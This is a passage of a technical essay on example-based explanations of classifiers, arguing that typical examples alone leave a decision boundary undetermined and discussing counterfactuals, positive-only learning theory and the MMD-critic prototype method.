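# Factual and Counterfactual Explanations: Why Typical Examples Alone Do Not Show a Classifier's Decision Boundary

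## Classifiers, decision boundaries and explanation by example

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes: an email to spam or not spam, a loan application to approval or refusal, a photograph to one of several hundred kinds of object. Most classifiers today learn their rule from labelled data, and the rule is usually too complicated for anyone to read. Showing examples is one way to explain it. A factual explanation shows inputs with the class the classifier gives them, often inputs that are typical of that class. A counterfactual explanation starts from one input and shows a small change that would move it into a different class. The two kinds of explanation give different information about where one class ends and the next begins.

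### From an input to a class

A classifier works on features of a loan applicant or a photograph, not on the applicant or photograph itself. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes features as pieces of information about the input. For a house, these might be its size, location and age. For an image, they might be single pixels, groups of pixels, or something more abstract that the model has learned to detect. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as a function from lists of feature values to labels, regardless of how it works internally.

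A neural network classifier usually computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard description. The text classifier in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is of this kind. It turns a short professional biography into a list of numbers, uses that list to compute a score for each occupation, and outputs the occupation with the highest score.

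With only two classes, one score is enough. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The answer is yes if the total reaches a fixed number and no otherwise.

### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The simplest case has one feature and a threshold. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the example of Alice, who is not eligible for a loan on an income of $20,000 and would have been eligible on $35,000. Suppose the lender's rule looks at income alone and approves from $35,000 upward. The possible inputs then form a line of incomes, and the boundary is a single point on it. (The two facts about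 Alice do not put it there by themselves. A threshold of $21,000 would fit them just as well. They locate the boundary only if $35,000 is the lowest income that would have been enough.)

Now add a second feature, the applicant's existing debt, and let the score be

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - \text{debt} - 35,$$

with everything in thousands of dollars and approval whenever the score is zero or more. Each applicant is now a point on a plane, and the boundary is the line on which income exceeds debt by exactly 35. No single income separates approval from refusal any more, because the income an applicant needs depends on the debt.

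Lee and colleagues define the decision boundary for any number of features and classes. A point lies on the boundary between two classes if an arbitrarily small step from it can switch the classifier's answer from one to the other, and the whole boundary is the union of these pairwise boundaries. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines the same boundary by taking the region of all inputs that receive a given class and combining the edges of these regions across all classes.

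*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the inputs where their scores are equal. With three or more classes, a tie isn't always a boundary. If "cat" and "dog" tie at 2 while "horse" scores 5, the classifier answers "horse" on both sides of the tie. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), which applies the idea to large language models, therefore requires the two tied classes to score higher than all the others.

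Paiton and colleagues write that a network used for classification can be described entirely by its boundaries. The boundaries, together with the class on each side, do determine which class the network assigns to each input, but not how high its scores are. Paiton and colleagues also warn about drawing boundaries in two dimensions. Projecting inputs with many features onto a flat page can put quite different inputs on the same spot and distort the distances between them. A flat slice through the space keeps the distances right but shows only two of the directions in which an input could change, and a small colour photograph has thousands. The loan picture is therefore useful for explaining the terms but a poor guide to the shape of an image classifier's boundary.

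### The kinds of example on one picture

With income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical, the boundary starts at 35 on the income axis and rises to the right at 45 degrees. The classifier approves applicants below and to the right of this line and refuses those above and to the left. The person asking for an explanation earns 40 and owes 25, which gives a score of −20 and a refusal.

| Point on the picture | Income | Debt | Score | Answer |
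|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input being explained | 40 | 25 | −20 | refuse |
| Similar applicant | 38 | 26 | −23 | refuse |
| Typical refused applicant | 25 | 50 | −60 | refuse |
| Typical approved applicant | 100 | 15 | 50 | approve |
| Counterfactual | 50 | 15 | 0 | approve |
| Semifactual | 55 | 25 | −5 | refuse |
| Boundary pair, one side | 60 | 25 | 0 | approve |
| Boundary pair, other side | 59.9 | 25 | −0.1 | refuse |

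The similar applicant and the two typical applicants are factual examples. The similar one lies very close to the input being explained. The typical ones, or prototypes, lie well inside their regions, where we assume many other applicants resemble them.

Papers differ somewhat on what makes an example typical. Jin and colleagues define it as the input to which the model assigns the highest probability of the class. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) places prototypes in the dense zones of the dataset. In the loan example, the first definition picks an applicant with an enormous income and no debt, and the lender may never have seen such an applicant. Here, "typical" has the second meaning and describes an example chosen to represent a class or a dense part of the data. A criticism is a real data point that the chosen prototypes represent badly, and it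 may lie near the decision boundary or far from it.

A counterfactual is an input close to the one being explained that the model puts in a different class. A semifactual is an input clearly different from the original that the model still puts in the same class. For example, the model would refuse this applicant even with an income of 55. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, rate a semifactual more highly the farther it is from the original input and the closer it is to the boundary, so an income of 55 is a better semifactual than 45.

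Poché and colleagues put the two definitions side by side. Write $h(x)$ for the class the model gives to input $x$, $\text{dist}$ for a measure of distance, and $\mathcal{X}_c$ for the set of inputs from which the explanation may come. Then

$$CF(x) = \underset{x' \in \mathcal{X}_c,\; h(x') \neq h(x)}{\arg\min}\ \text{dist}(x, x') \qquad\qquad SF(x) = \underset{x' \in \mathcal{X}_c,\; h(x') = h(x)}{\arg\max}\ \text{dist}(x, x').$$

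The counterfactual is the nearest point with a different prediction, and the semifactual is the farthest point with the same one.

Two properties of a counterfactual are packed into the first formula. It is valid if it changes the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would. Minimality depends on the set $\mathcal{X}_c$. If any income and debt will do, the nearest approved point to our applicant is an income of 50 with a debt of 15, about 14 units away in a straight line. If the lender restricts the choice to real past applicants, and the nearest approved one happens to be the typical applicant in the table, the counterfactual is about 61 units away. It is still valid, but it no longer marks the boundary. (For an approved applicant there is strictly no nearest refused point, since the line belongs to the approved side and refusals come as close to it as one likes. Otto and colleagues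 get round this by counting the boundary as part of both regions.)

The second formula is not enough on its own. Among the refused applicants in the table, the farthest from the input being explained is the typical one, with an income of 25 and a debt of 50. The resulting explanation, "Even if you earned far less and owed twice as much, we would still refuse you", is true but useless. Poché and colleagues therefore also require a semifactual to lie close to the boundary and in the direction of the nearest input with a different class.

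A boundary pair is two nearly identical inputs that the model puts in different classes. *VeriX* (2022), which presents a method for explaining neural networks, shows several such pairs along a boundary. In each pair, one input keeps the original prediction, and changing one more feature produces the other input, which gets a different prediction. A counterfactual and a semifactual can form a boundary pair if they are close enough together, but those in the table are not.

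With two classes, a counterfactual can only change the answer to the other class, but with more, someone has to choose the new class. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact", for what happened, and "foil", for the alternative the questioner has in mind. For example, that Elizabeth was hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

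The foil class is the alternative in the question "why this class and not that one?" Jacovi and colleagues illustrate it with the biography of a dentist affiliated with a medical centre. The affiliation helps explain the label "dentist" if the foil class is "accountant", but hardly helps if it is "surgeon". A shared feature is found in members of both classes and does not tell them apart by itself. A feature is decisive if changing it alone moves the input into the foil class. Income and debt are both decisive for our loan applicant, since either raising income to 60 or cutting debt to 5 would be enough.

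*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticizes the frequent conflation of "contrastive" and "counterfactual". A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, whereas a counterfactual one identifies a minimal change to the input. Poché and colleagues use "contrastive" as an umbrella term for counterfactuals and semifactuals. Their taxonomy of example-based explanations also includes influential instances, the training examples whose removal would most alter the model, and concepts, such as "trunk" or "branch", conveyed through samples that share them. Neither plays much part in what follows.

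### Four uses of the word "factual"

"Factual" is a less settled word than "counterfactual", and a reader who moves between papers can easily go wrong.

- **The input being explained.** *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) pairs each "factual example" with its altered counterpart.
- **A similar training example.** This is how Poché and colleagues use it. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, give the loan version: another woman with rather little money did not get the credit either.
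- **A typical example.** Mertes and colleagues count prototypes among factual explanations too.
- **A plain request for a label.** For Otto and colleagues a "factual query" submits an input and gets back its class. The same paper calls the input being explained the "factual instance".

Here a factual example is an input shown with the class the model gives it, chosen because it is typical of that class or similar to the input being explained. The class shown must be the model's own because Jin and colleagues allow a similar example to have a different prediction from the input being explained, and Poché and colleagues point out that showing such an example to support a decision will only confuse people.

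### The data, one decision, and the rule

People who ask for an explanation of a classifier may want to understand the data, a single decision, or the model's rule.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a feature can be informative in the data without affecting a model's output. They trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then compared two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among features. The method that respects correlations in the data gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model uses. The method that breaks those correlations gave it none. The first result is sensible for a doctor interested in mortality, but it misleads a person who wants to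 know what would change this model's output, since altering body mass index alone would change nothing.

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish between explaining an outcome, which is a single decision, and explaining a model, which is the rule behind its decisions. Amgoud and Cooper describe a toy classifier small enough to show both. It recommends an outing based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and a friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing), so there are only nine possible inputs. It recommends the beach only when the day is hot, and on every hot day. The explanation "Had it not been hot, the answer would not have been the beach" is therefore true of every beach case and is part of the rule.

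On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the answer is the mountain. Any change to the temperature alone or to the activity alone changes that answer. But the answer is also the mountain on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing, so although mildness and climbing explain the first decision, neither is required for the class.

An example can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. According to Poché and colleagues, people mostly select prototypes without consulting the model, and prototypes chosen that way describe the dataset. A counterfactual is built around one of the model's decisions. Good performance on the data does not determine the model's decision rule either. Lee and colleagues note that two models can have similar accuracy and quite different boundaries.

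The question here is what a person can work out about a model's rule from a few examples of any kind, specifically where the model's answer changes among inputs they have not seen. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and colleagues (2019) ask a local version of this question, which is how well a user could guess the boundary around one input after seeing a handful of counterfactuals.

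## Why typical examples leave the boundary open

Someone who sees a few typical members of a class learns how the classifier labels those inputs and has to guess how it labels all others. Many different rules assign the same labels to typical inputs but different labels to inputs near the boundary.

1. An example shown with its class rules out a candidate rule only if that rule puts the example in a different class.
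2. For any handful of typical inputs, many candidate rules agree with the model on all of them and still place the boundary somewhere else.
3. Therefore the typical inputs rule out none of these candidates, and a person with nothing else to go on cannot tell which one the model follows.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 depends on which rules the person considers possible, and the best objection to the argument concerns this dependence.

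### Four rules and six examples

Suppose every input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model outputs yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$. A viewer who doesn't know this is considering that rule and three others: $x_1 \ge 4$, $x_2 \ge 7$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$. The explanation shows three typical yes inputs, (5, 8), (4.8, 8.2) and (5.1, 7.9). Each has $x_1$ above 4, $x_2$ above 7 and a sum of 13, so all four rules give yes for all three inputs, and the viewer has learned nothing about which rule is right.

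Adding three typical no inputs, (5, 2), (4.9, 1.8) and (5.2, 2.1), eliminates the rule $x_1 \ge 4$. In all three, $x_1$ is still about 5, so this rule wrongly classifies them as yes. The other two rival rules classify them as no, as the model does.

| Input | $x_2 \ge 4$ (the model) | $x_1 \ge 4$ | $x_2 \ge 7$ | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three typical yes inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
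| The three typical no inputs | no | yes | no | no |
| (5, 5), not shown | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (2, 6), not shown | yes | no | no | no |
| (8, 3), not shown | no | yes | no | yes |

The three remaining rules disagree about every input in the lower part of the table. The rule $x_2 \ge 7$ puts the boundary three units too high. The boundary of $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$ slopes at 45 degrees, while the model's is flat.

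Nor are these the only survivors. Any rule of the form $x_2 \ge c$ fits all six examples as long as $c$ is above 2.1 and no higher than 7.9. The tilt is even less certain. The rule $15x_1 + x_2 \ge 80.2$ also classifies all six correctly, although it gives $x_1$ fifteen times the weight of $x_2$ and its boundary is within four degrees of vertical. More typical examples of the same sort would hardly help. If two yes inputs lie on one side of a straight line, everything between them lies on that side too, so a further yes example from between the first ones removes no straight-line rule at all. (A counterfactual would remove more, as a later section works out.)

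The examples would be more informative if they came with their margins as well as their classes. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) defines the margin of an input as its distance to the decision boundary, so every input closer to it than that has the same class. The margin of (5, 8) is 4 under the model's rule, about 2.8 under $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$, and 1 under either of the other two rules. Knowing the margin would therefore rule out most of the rival rules, but a prototype normally comes without it.

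A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that perform about equally well on the same task. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites a finding by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun that the predictions of such models vary especially strongly near decision boundaries. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Sarwate (2023) draws the boundaries of two such models. The models disagree on exactly the inputs between the two curves.

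Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundaries of several networks around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They used only images that the networks classified correctly. Some of the networks had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. These networks' boundaries were flatter and farther from the images than those of ordinarily trained networks. Nobody could infer this difference from the images and their labels, because both kinds of network gave the images the same labels.

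Unlike a typical loan applicant, a typical image can be close to the decision boundary. In the same measurements, Paiton and colleagues found about 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a change too small to notice would carry an image across the ordinarily trained network's boundary. The argument holds whether typical images are near the boundary or far from it, because it requires only that the examples fit several boundaries. A picture of a deer, for example, looks the same whether the nearest boundary is close or distant.

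### Shared features and the edge of a class

Typical examples of a class don't show which features it shares with other classes or where the class ends. Adding examples from a second class helps show the shared features but does little to show where either class ends.

In all three yes inputs, $x_1$ is about 5 and $x_2$ is about 8. A viewer who sees only these inputs has no reason to treat one regularity as more important than the other, because they haven't seen that $x_1$ is also about 5 in typical no inputs. The slogan "factual examples show only one class" is imprecise, since a factual explanation can include examples from several classes. It can also be read to mean that shared features are missing from examples of one class. Those features are visible, but nothing marks them as shared. For example, nothing in the dentist's biography indicates that surgeons' biographies mention the medical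 centre too.

Poché and colleagues point out that if two examples are both red and round, a person may think colour matters when the model relies on shape. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for a similar difference between models, where models of comparable performance reach the same decision on an input but rely on different features. The evidence comes from comparing feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, across pairs of models that agree on the class. This evidence is at best suggestive because, as the paper warns, two models with different attributions may still work in the same way.

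With the typical no inputs added, the viewer can see that an $x_1$ of about 5 occurs in both classes, which rules out the rule $x_1 \ge 4$. But $x_1$ may still matter. The rule "yes if $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \ge 4$" also fits all six examples, and under that rule an input whose $x_1$ is 3 gets a no whatever its $x_2$ is. When both classes share a feature, the model may ignore it, or may require it for a yes even though the typical no inputs also have it. The six examples can't distinguish these possibilities for $x_1$ because their $x_1$ values are nearly the same.

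Typical examples leave the class boundary almost as uncertain as before. Typical yes inputs alone are compatible with any threshold on $x_2$ up to 7.9. Adding typical no inputs raises the lower limit to 2.1, so the threshold could still be anywhere in the remaining 5.8 units.

### Learning from positive examples only

Learning theory calls the examples positive when a learner sees members of only one class. Research on this case goes back to 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone, as children largely seem to do. In his model, the learner knows a list of candidate languages, each a set of sentences. A teacher picks one and presents its sentences in any order, with repetitions allowed, so that every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a candidate. The learner succeeds if, for every candidate and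 every order of presentation, there is a point after which it always names the right language.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) reviews Gold's simplest results. If every candidate language is finite, the learner can succeed by always guessing the set of sentences seen so far. The guess is correct from the time the last new sentence appears.

This no longer holds if a single infinite candidate is added. Suppose the finite candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the infinite one is the set of all positive whole numbers. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a plain version of the proof. The teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then presents 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these finite sets, the teacher keeps presenting that set's members, and the learner fails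 on that set. If the learner guesses each finite set in turn, the teacher presents every positive whole number but the learner never settles on a guess, so it fails on the infinite set.

Negative examples (items labelled as non-members) remove the difficulty. *On the Limits of Language Generation* explains that the learner can guess the infinite set until it sees a non-member, after which the only remaining candidates are finite sets.

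Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the candidates relate to one another, not from how complicated they are. The four rules above are very simple, but every input with $x_2 \ge 7$ also has $x_2 \ge 4$, so if the narrower rule were the true one, no positive example could refute the broader one. If no input satisfied more than one candidate, a single positive example would identify the right one.

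Gold's learner has unlimited time, but a person reading an explanation sees perhaps three examples. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show how much this matters with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can succeed in Gold's sense by guessing the second set until a string of odd length appears. Yet no fixed number of examples guarantees a right answer, because they might all have even length even if the true set is all strings.

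Their main result is that, for any list of infinite candidate languages, there is a method that eventually produces only new, correct members of the true language, even where Gold's task of identifying that language is impossible. The four rules show how this can happen. All of them accept (6, 9), so a viewer can be certain that this new point belongs to the class without knowing which rule is right. Producing more good examples is therefore weak evidence that someone knows where the class ends.

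A statistical version of the problem is closer to modern classifiers. The learner receives random members of the yes class, but the quality of its rule depends on its errors over all inputs, no inputs included. Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, remarked in 1984 that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed but might prefer not to discuss the attributes of non-elephants. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, point to the obvious trap, which is that a rule answering yes to everything fits every possible sample of positive examples. (The title refers to a family of rules on an enormous infinite set of inputs. Whether a certain kind of learner exists for that family depends on assumptions beyond the standard axioms of set theory.)

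*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines two sets that a learner can use to classify cautiously. The version space is the set of candidate rules that classify every example seen as positive. The closure is the set of inputs that every rule in the version space classifies as positive. A learner that classifies only inputs in the closure as positive never produces a false positive, provided the true rule is among the candidates. This guarantee does not determine how much of the class the learner misses.

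For rules of the form $x_2 \ge c$, the closure consists of every input whose $x_2$ is at least the smallest value among the yes examples, and it misses very little. With 100 random yes inputs, the chance that it misses more than 5% of the class is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. According to the same paper, the method works more generally if the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate and the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility, is finite.

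If the boundary may tilt, positive examples are no longer enough. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) list straight-line boundaries in two dimensions among the families that no learner can learn from positive examples alone. Suppose there are a thousand possible inputs, arranged on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so any one of them might be the only no. Now suppose the learner has seen 20 yes inputs. If it answers no to all the rest, it may miss almost the whole class. If it answers yes to all the rest, it may be wrong about one input, and that input could make up half of everything the classifier is given. The 20 examples would look the same in either case, and if a learner uses more examples, the same problem arises on a circle with more points. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis also show that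 learning becomes possible when the learner is given unlabelled inputs from a reference population that covers the real one well enough.

For straight-line rules, the closure is the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. The three typical yes inputs lie on one line, so this shape is a segment less than half a unit long, and a viewer could be sure only about the inputs on it.

These theorems assume random members of the class, and typical examples are less informative than random ones. The threshold rule was learnable because a random sample eventually includes a yes input with an $x_2$ close to 4. Choosing typical examples leaves such inputs out. If the viewer sees only yes inputs from around (5, 8), the smallest $x_2$ stays near 7.9 no matter how many there are, and the viewer can't tell how the classifier labels inputs with $x_2$ between 4 and 7.9. Adding typical examples from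 the other class doesn't solve this. Random examples of both classes are enough to learn any straight-line rule to any desired accuracy, but typical examples of both are not, because the selection still leaves out inputs near the boundary.

### When typical examples do fix the boundary

A critic can reply that all this assumes a viewer who knows too little. Given the right background knowledge, typical examples fix the boundary exactly. The cleanest case is a nearest-prototype classifier, which stores one typical example for each class and assigns every input to the class of the closer one. If $p$ is the yes prototype and $q$ the no prototype, it answers yes when

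$$\lVert x - p\rVert^2 \le \lVert x - q\rVert^2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad 2(p - q)\cdot x \ge \lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2.$$

The boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from $p$ to $q$. For $p = (5, 8)$ and $q = (5, 2)$, the condition becomes $12x_2 \ge 60$, or $x_2 \ge 5$. These two examples determine the whole boundary, even though neither is near it. This case is relevant in practice, since Poché and colleagues describe models that designers build around prototypes so that people can understand them.

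The reply is correct, and premise 2 is false for a viewer who knows enough. But that viewer has to know that the model compares inputs with prototypes, that the examples shown are the prototypes it actually uses, and how it measures distance.

The model in the worked example, $x_2 \ge 4$, is equivalent to a nearest-prototype rule with prototypes at (5, 8) and (5, 0). A viewer who sees (5, 2) instead of (5, 0) will put the boundary at $x_2 = 5$ and misclassify every input with $x_2$ between 4 and 5. Nothing about (5, 2) would alert the viewer to the mistake, because it is also a good example of a no.

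The boundary depends just as much on how distance is measured. Suppose the prototypes are (4.8, 8.2) and (5.2, 2.1), with both features in centimetres. Their bisector is about four degrees from horizontal. If the model receives $x_1$ in millimetres, differences in $x_1$ count ten times as much, and the same two prototypes produce a boundary at about 81 degrees on the original axes. Both boundaries classify all six examples correctly. According to Poché and colleagues, researchers measure similarity on the raw features, on weighted features or on a network's internal representation of the input, and it is unclear whether any of these is best.

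Knowing the form of the rule in a weaker sense may not be enough. A viewer who knows only that the model applies some threshold to $x_2$ still has the whole range from 2.1 to 7.9 to choose from. What made the nearest-prototype case work was knowledge of how the boundary depends on the examples. A short enough list of candidates can do the job too: if the rule must be either $x_1 \ge 4$ or $x_2 \ge 4$, then (5, 2) decides the matter. The argument from typical examples is therefore always relative to the rules that a viewer cannot already exclude. (A viewer can also gain ground by querying the model on inputs of their own, or by knowing that a teacher chose the examples to single out one rule. Later sections deal with both.)

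People might extrapolate as if every model were a nearest-prototype classifier, by assigning each new input to the class of the nearest example they were shown. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* describes a hypothetical user who does roughly this, and treats it as a best case of rational guessing. Such a user always arrives at a definite boundary, but typical examples give them no way to check whether it is the model's boundary.

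Paiton and colleagues found that neural networks with identical architectures had noticeably different boundary shapes when they were trained differently. So someone who knew a network's architecture but not its learned weights couldn't work out its boundary from a set of typical images.

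## How typical examples are chosen, and what unusual ones add

In a large dataset, such as a million images, an algorithm has to choose the typical examples, and most such algorithms pick points that summarize the data well. MMD-critic chooses prototypes this way and then adds criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced it in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* because they thought prototypes alone rarely convey what a complicated dataset is like. Criticisms correct the false impression of the data that prototypes can give, but the method has no particular tendency to find the decision boundary.

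### Prototypes as a summary of the data

MMD-critic starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kim and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x - y\rVert^2\right),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses the kernel to measure how different two collections of points are. For a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a set of $m$ prototypes $z_1, \dots, z_m$ taken from it, the squared MMD is

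$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity within the dataset. It is the same whichever prototypes we choose, so making the MMD small amounts to making the following score large:

$$J = \underbrace{\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j)}_{\text{relevance}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)}_{\text{redundancy}}.$$

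Relevance is high when the prototypes resemble many data points, and redundancy is high when they resemble each other.

Suppose a lender records only how many years each of eight past applicants has spent in their current job: 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 20 and 21. If $\gamma$ is set so that two applicants one year apart have a similarity of 1/2, then two applicants two years apart have a similarity of 1/16, and from three years on the similarity is practically zero.

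The method adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the point that gives the highest score. For a single prototype, 3 and 11 tie at −0.5, since each has a close neighbour on both sides. If the method takes 3 first, adding 4 next would give a relevance of 0.445 and a redundancy of 0.75, because 3 and 4 are so alike. The score would be about −0.305. Adding 20 would give −0.0625. Adding 11 would give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so 11 becomes the second prototype.

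Adding points one at a time (a greedy search) can miss the best set. A 1978 theorem guarantees that greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score has a suitable kind of diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues gave conditions under which the theorem applies to their score. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, states one of them: if identical points have a similarity of 1, no two different data points may have a similarity above $1/(n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3)$. For a thousand points, that is about one in a billion. With a kernel that narrow, hardly any two points resemble each other, so one set of prototypes scores about as well as any other of the same size. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and greedy search does find the best pair in the example, the guarantee doesn't cover the settings where the choice of prototypes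 matters.

### What counts as a criticism

Having fixed the prototypes, the method compares two averages at each data point $x$. The difference between them is the witness function:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j).$$

A large positive value means $x$ has many neighbours in the data but few among the prototypes, so the prototypes under-represent that region. A large negative value means they over-represent it. The values for the eight applicants, with 3 and 11 as prototypes, are as follows.

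| Years in current job | Average similarity to the data | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 (the prototypes) | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| 2, 4, 10 and 12 | 0.195 | 0.250 | −0.055 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.188 | 0.000 | 0.188 |

Criticisms are the remaining points with the largest witness values, ignoring the sign. Here 20 and 21 tie for first place. Say the method takes 20. If it wants a second criticism, 21 has the next largest value but would tell the viewer almost nothing new. Kim and colleagues therefore add a diversity term, so that the method picks the set $C$ that maximizes

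$$\sum_{x \in C} |f(x)| + \log\det K_C,$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms. The determinant of this table is 1 when the criticisms have nothing in common and shrinks towards 0 as they become alike. For 20 and 21 the total is 0.375 − 0.288 = 0.087. Pairing 20 with 2, 4, 10 or 12 gives 0.242, so one of those four applicants becomes the second criticism.

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that this step looked like an outlier detector and that the experiments didn't compare it with any existing one. The complaint about the missing comparison is fair, but the comparison to an outlier detector is only partly right. Having neighbours raises a point's witness value, so a small group that the prototypes leave out scores higher than an isolated point. If a ninth applicant had spent 40 years in the job, with nobody nearby, their witness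 value would be 1/9, or 0.11, while the applicants with 20 and 21 years would still have 0.17 each. In their slides, Kim and colleagues call prototypes the majorities in the data and criticisms the minorities.

### Why a criticism need not lie near the boundary

Now suppose the lender's classifier approves anyone with at least 7 years in the job. The first criticism, 20, is 13 years from this boundary, farther than either prototype. The method gives practically the same score to all four candidates for second criticism, although 4 and 10 are the applicants nearest the boundary and 2 and 12 are two years farther from it.

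The classifier doesn't appear in any of the formulas, so the prototypes and criticisms stay the same if the threshold moves from 7 years to 9 or 15. A threshold of 2.9 years would put the boundary right beside the prototype at 3 years.

The 20-year applicant can still teach a viewer something about the classifier if the explanation shows the classifier's answer. After seeing the lender refuse an applicant with 3 years in the job and approve one with 11, a viewer might suspect that it approves people with 7 to 15 years and refuses those close to retirement. Seeing it approve the 20-year applicant rules this out, whereas a third applicant with around 11 years would not. But the viewer doesn't learn where between 3 and 11 years approval begins, which the typical examples also left unclear.

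Kim and colleagues found the same sort of criticisms in photographs. They ran the method on pairs of dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, describing each picture by 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A spaniel in a costume is an unusual picture of a spaniel, but the costume doesn't make it look like another breed. (A different criticism might: if a few spaniels in the data really did resemble setters, and the prototypes left them out, the method could choose one of them.)

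One version of the method takes classes into account by setting the similarity between points with different labels to zero, so that members of one class no longer help to represent another. Someone could use the classifier's predictions in place of the true labels. These would show which side of the boundary each data point is on, but not how far away the boundary is. In the slides, Kim and colleagues list model-dependent kernels as future work.

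### How MMD-critic did in its tests

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes, without the criticisms, on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits. They built a nearest-prototype classifier and counted its errors on new digits. It did about as well as classifiers built with two older methods for choosing prototypes, and sometimes better. The first few prototypes reduced errors especially quickly.

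The nearest-prototype classifier draws its own boundary, and the test compared its answers with the true digits. The test therefore measured that classifier's accuracy, not how well prototypes explain an existing model. Some of the sets contained thousands of prototypes, far more than anyone would read as an explanation.

The two older methods are K-medoids, which picks central data points to represent clusters, and the method Bien and Tibshirani (2012) proposed in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*. They found that nearest-prototype rules built on K-medoids have an erratic boundary where classes overlap, because K-medoids picks each class's prototypes without using data from the other classes. Their own method captured the shape of the boundary. So prototypes that summarize each class well don't always produce a good boundary, even for a rule that depends only on prototypes.

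The second test was a pilot study with four people, all men. Each question showed a new picture and six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to say which group the picture belonged to. Each person answered three practice questions and then 18 scored ones. Kim and colleagues varied what the participants saw of each group.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
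|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

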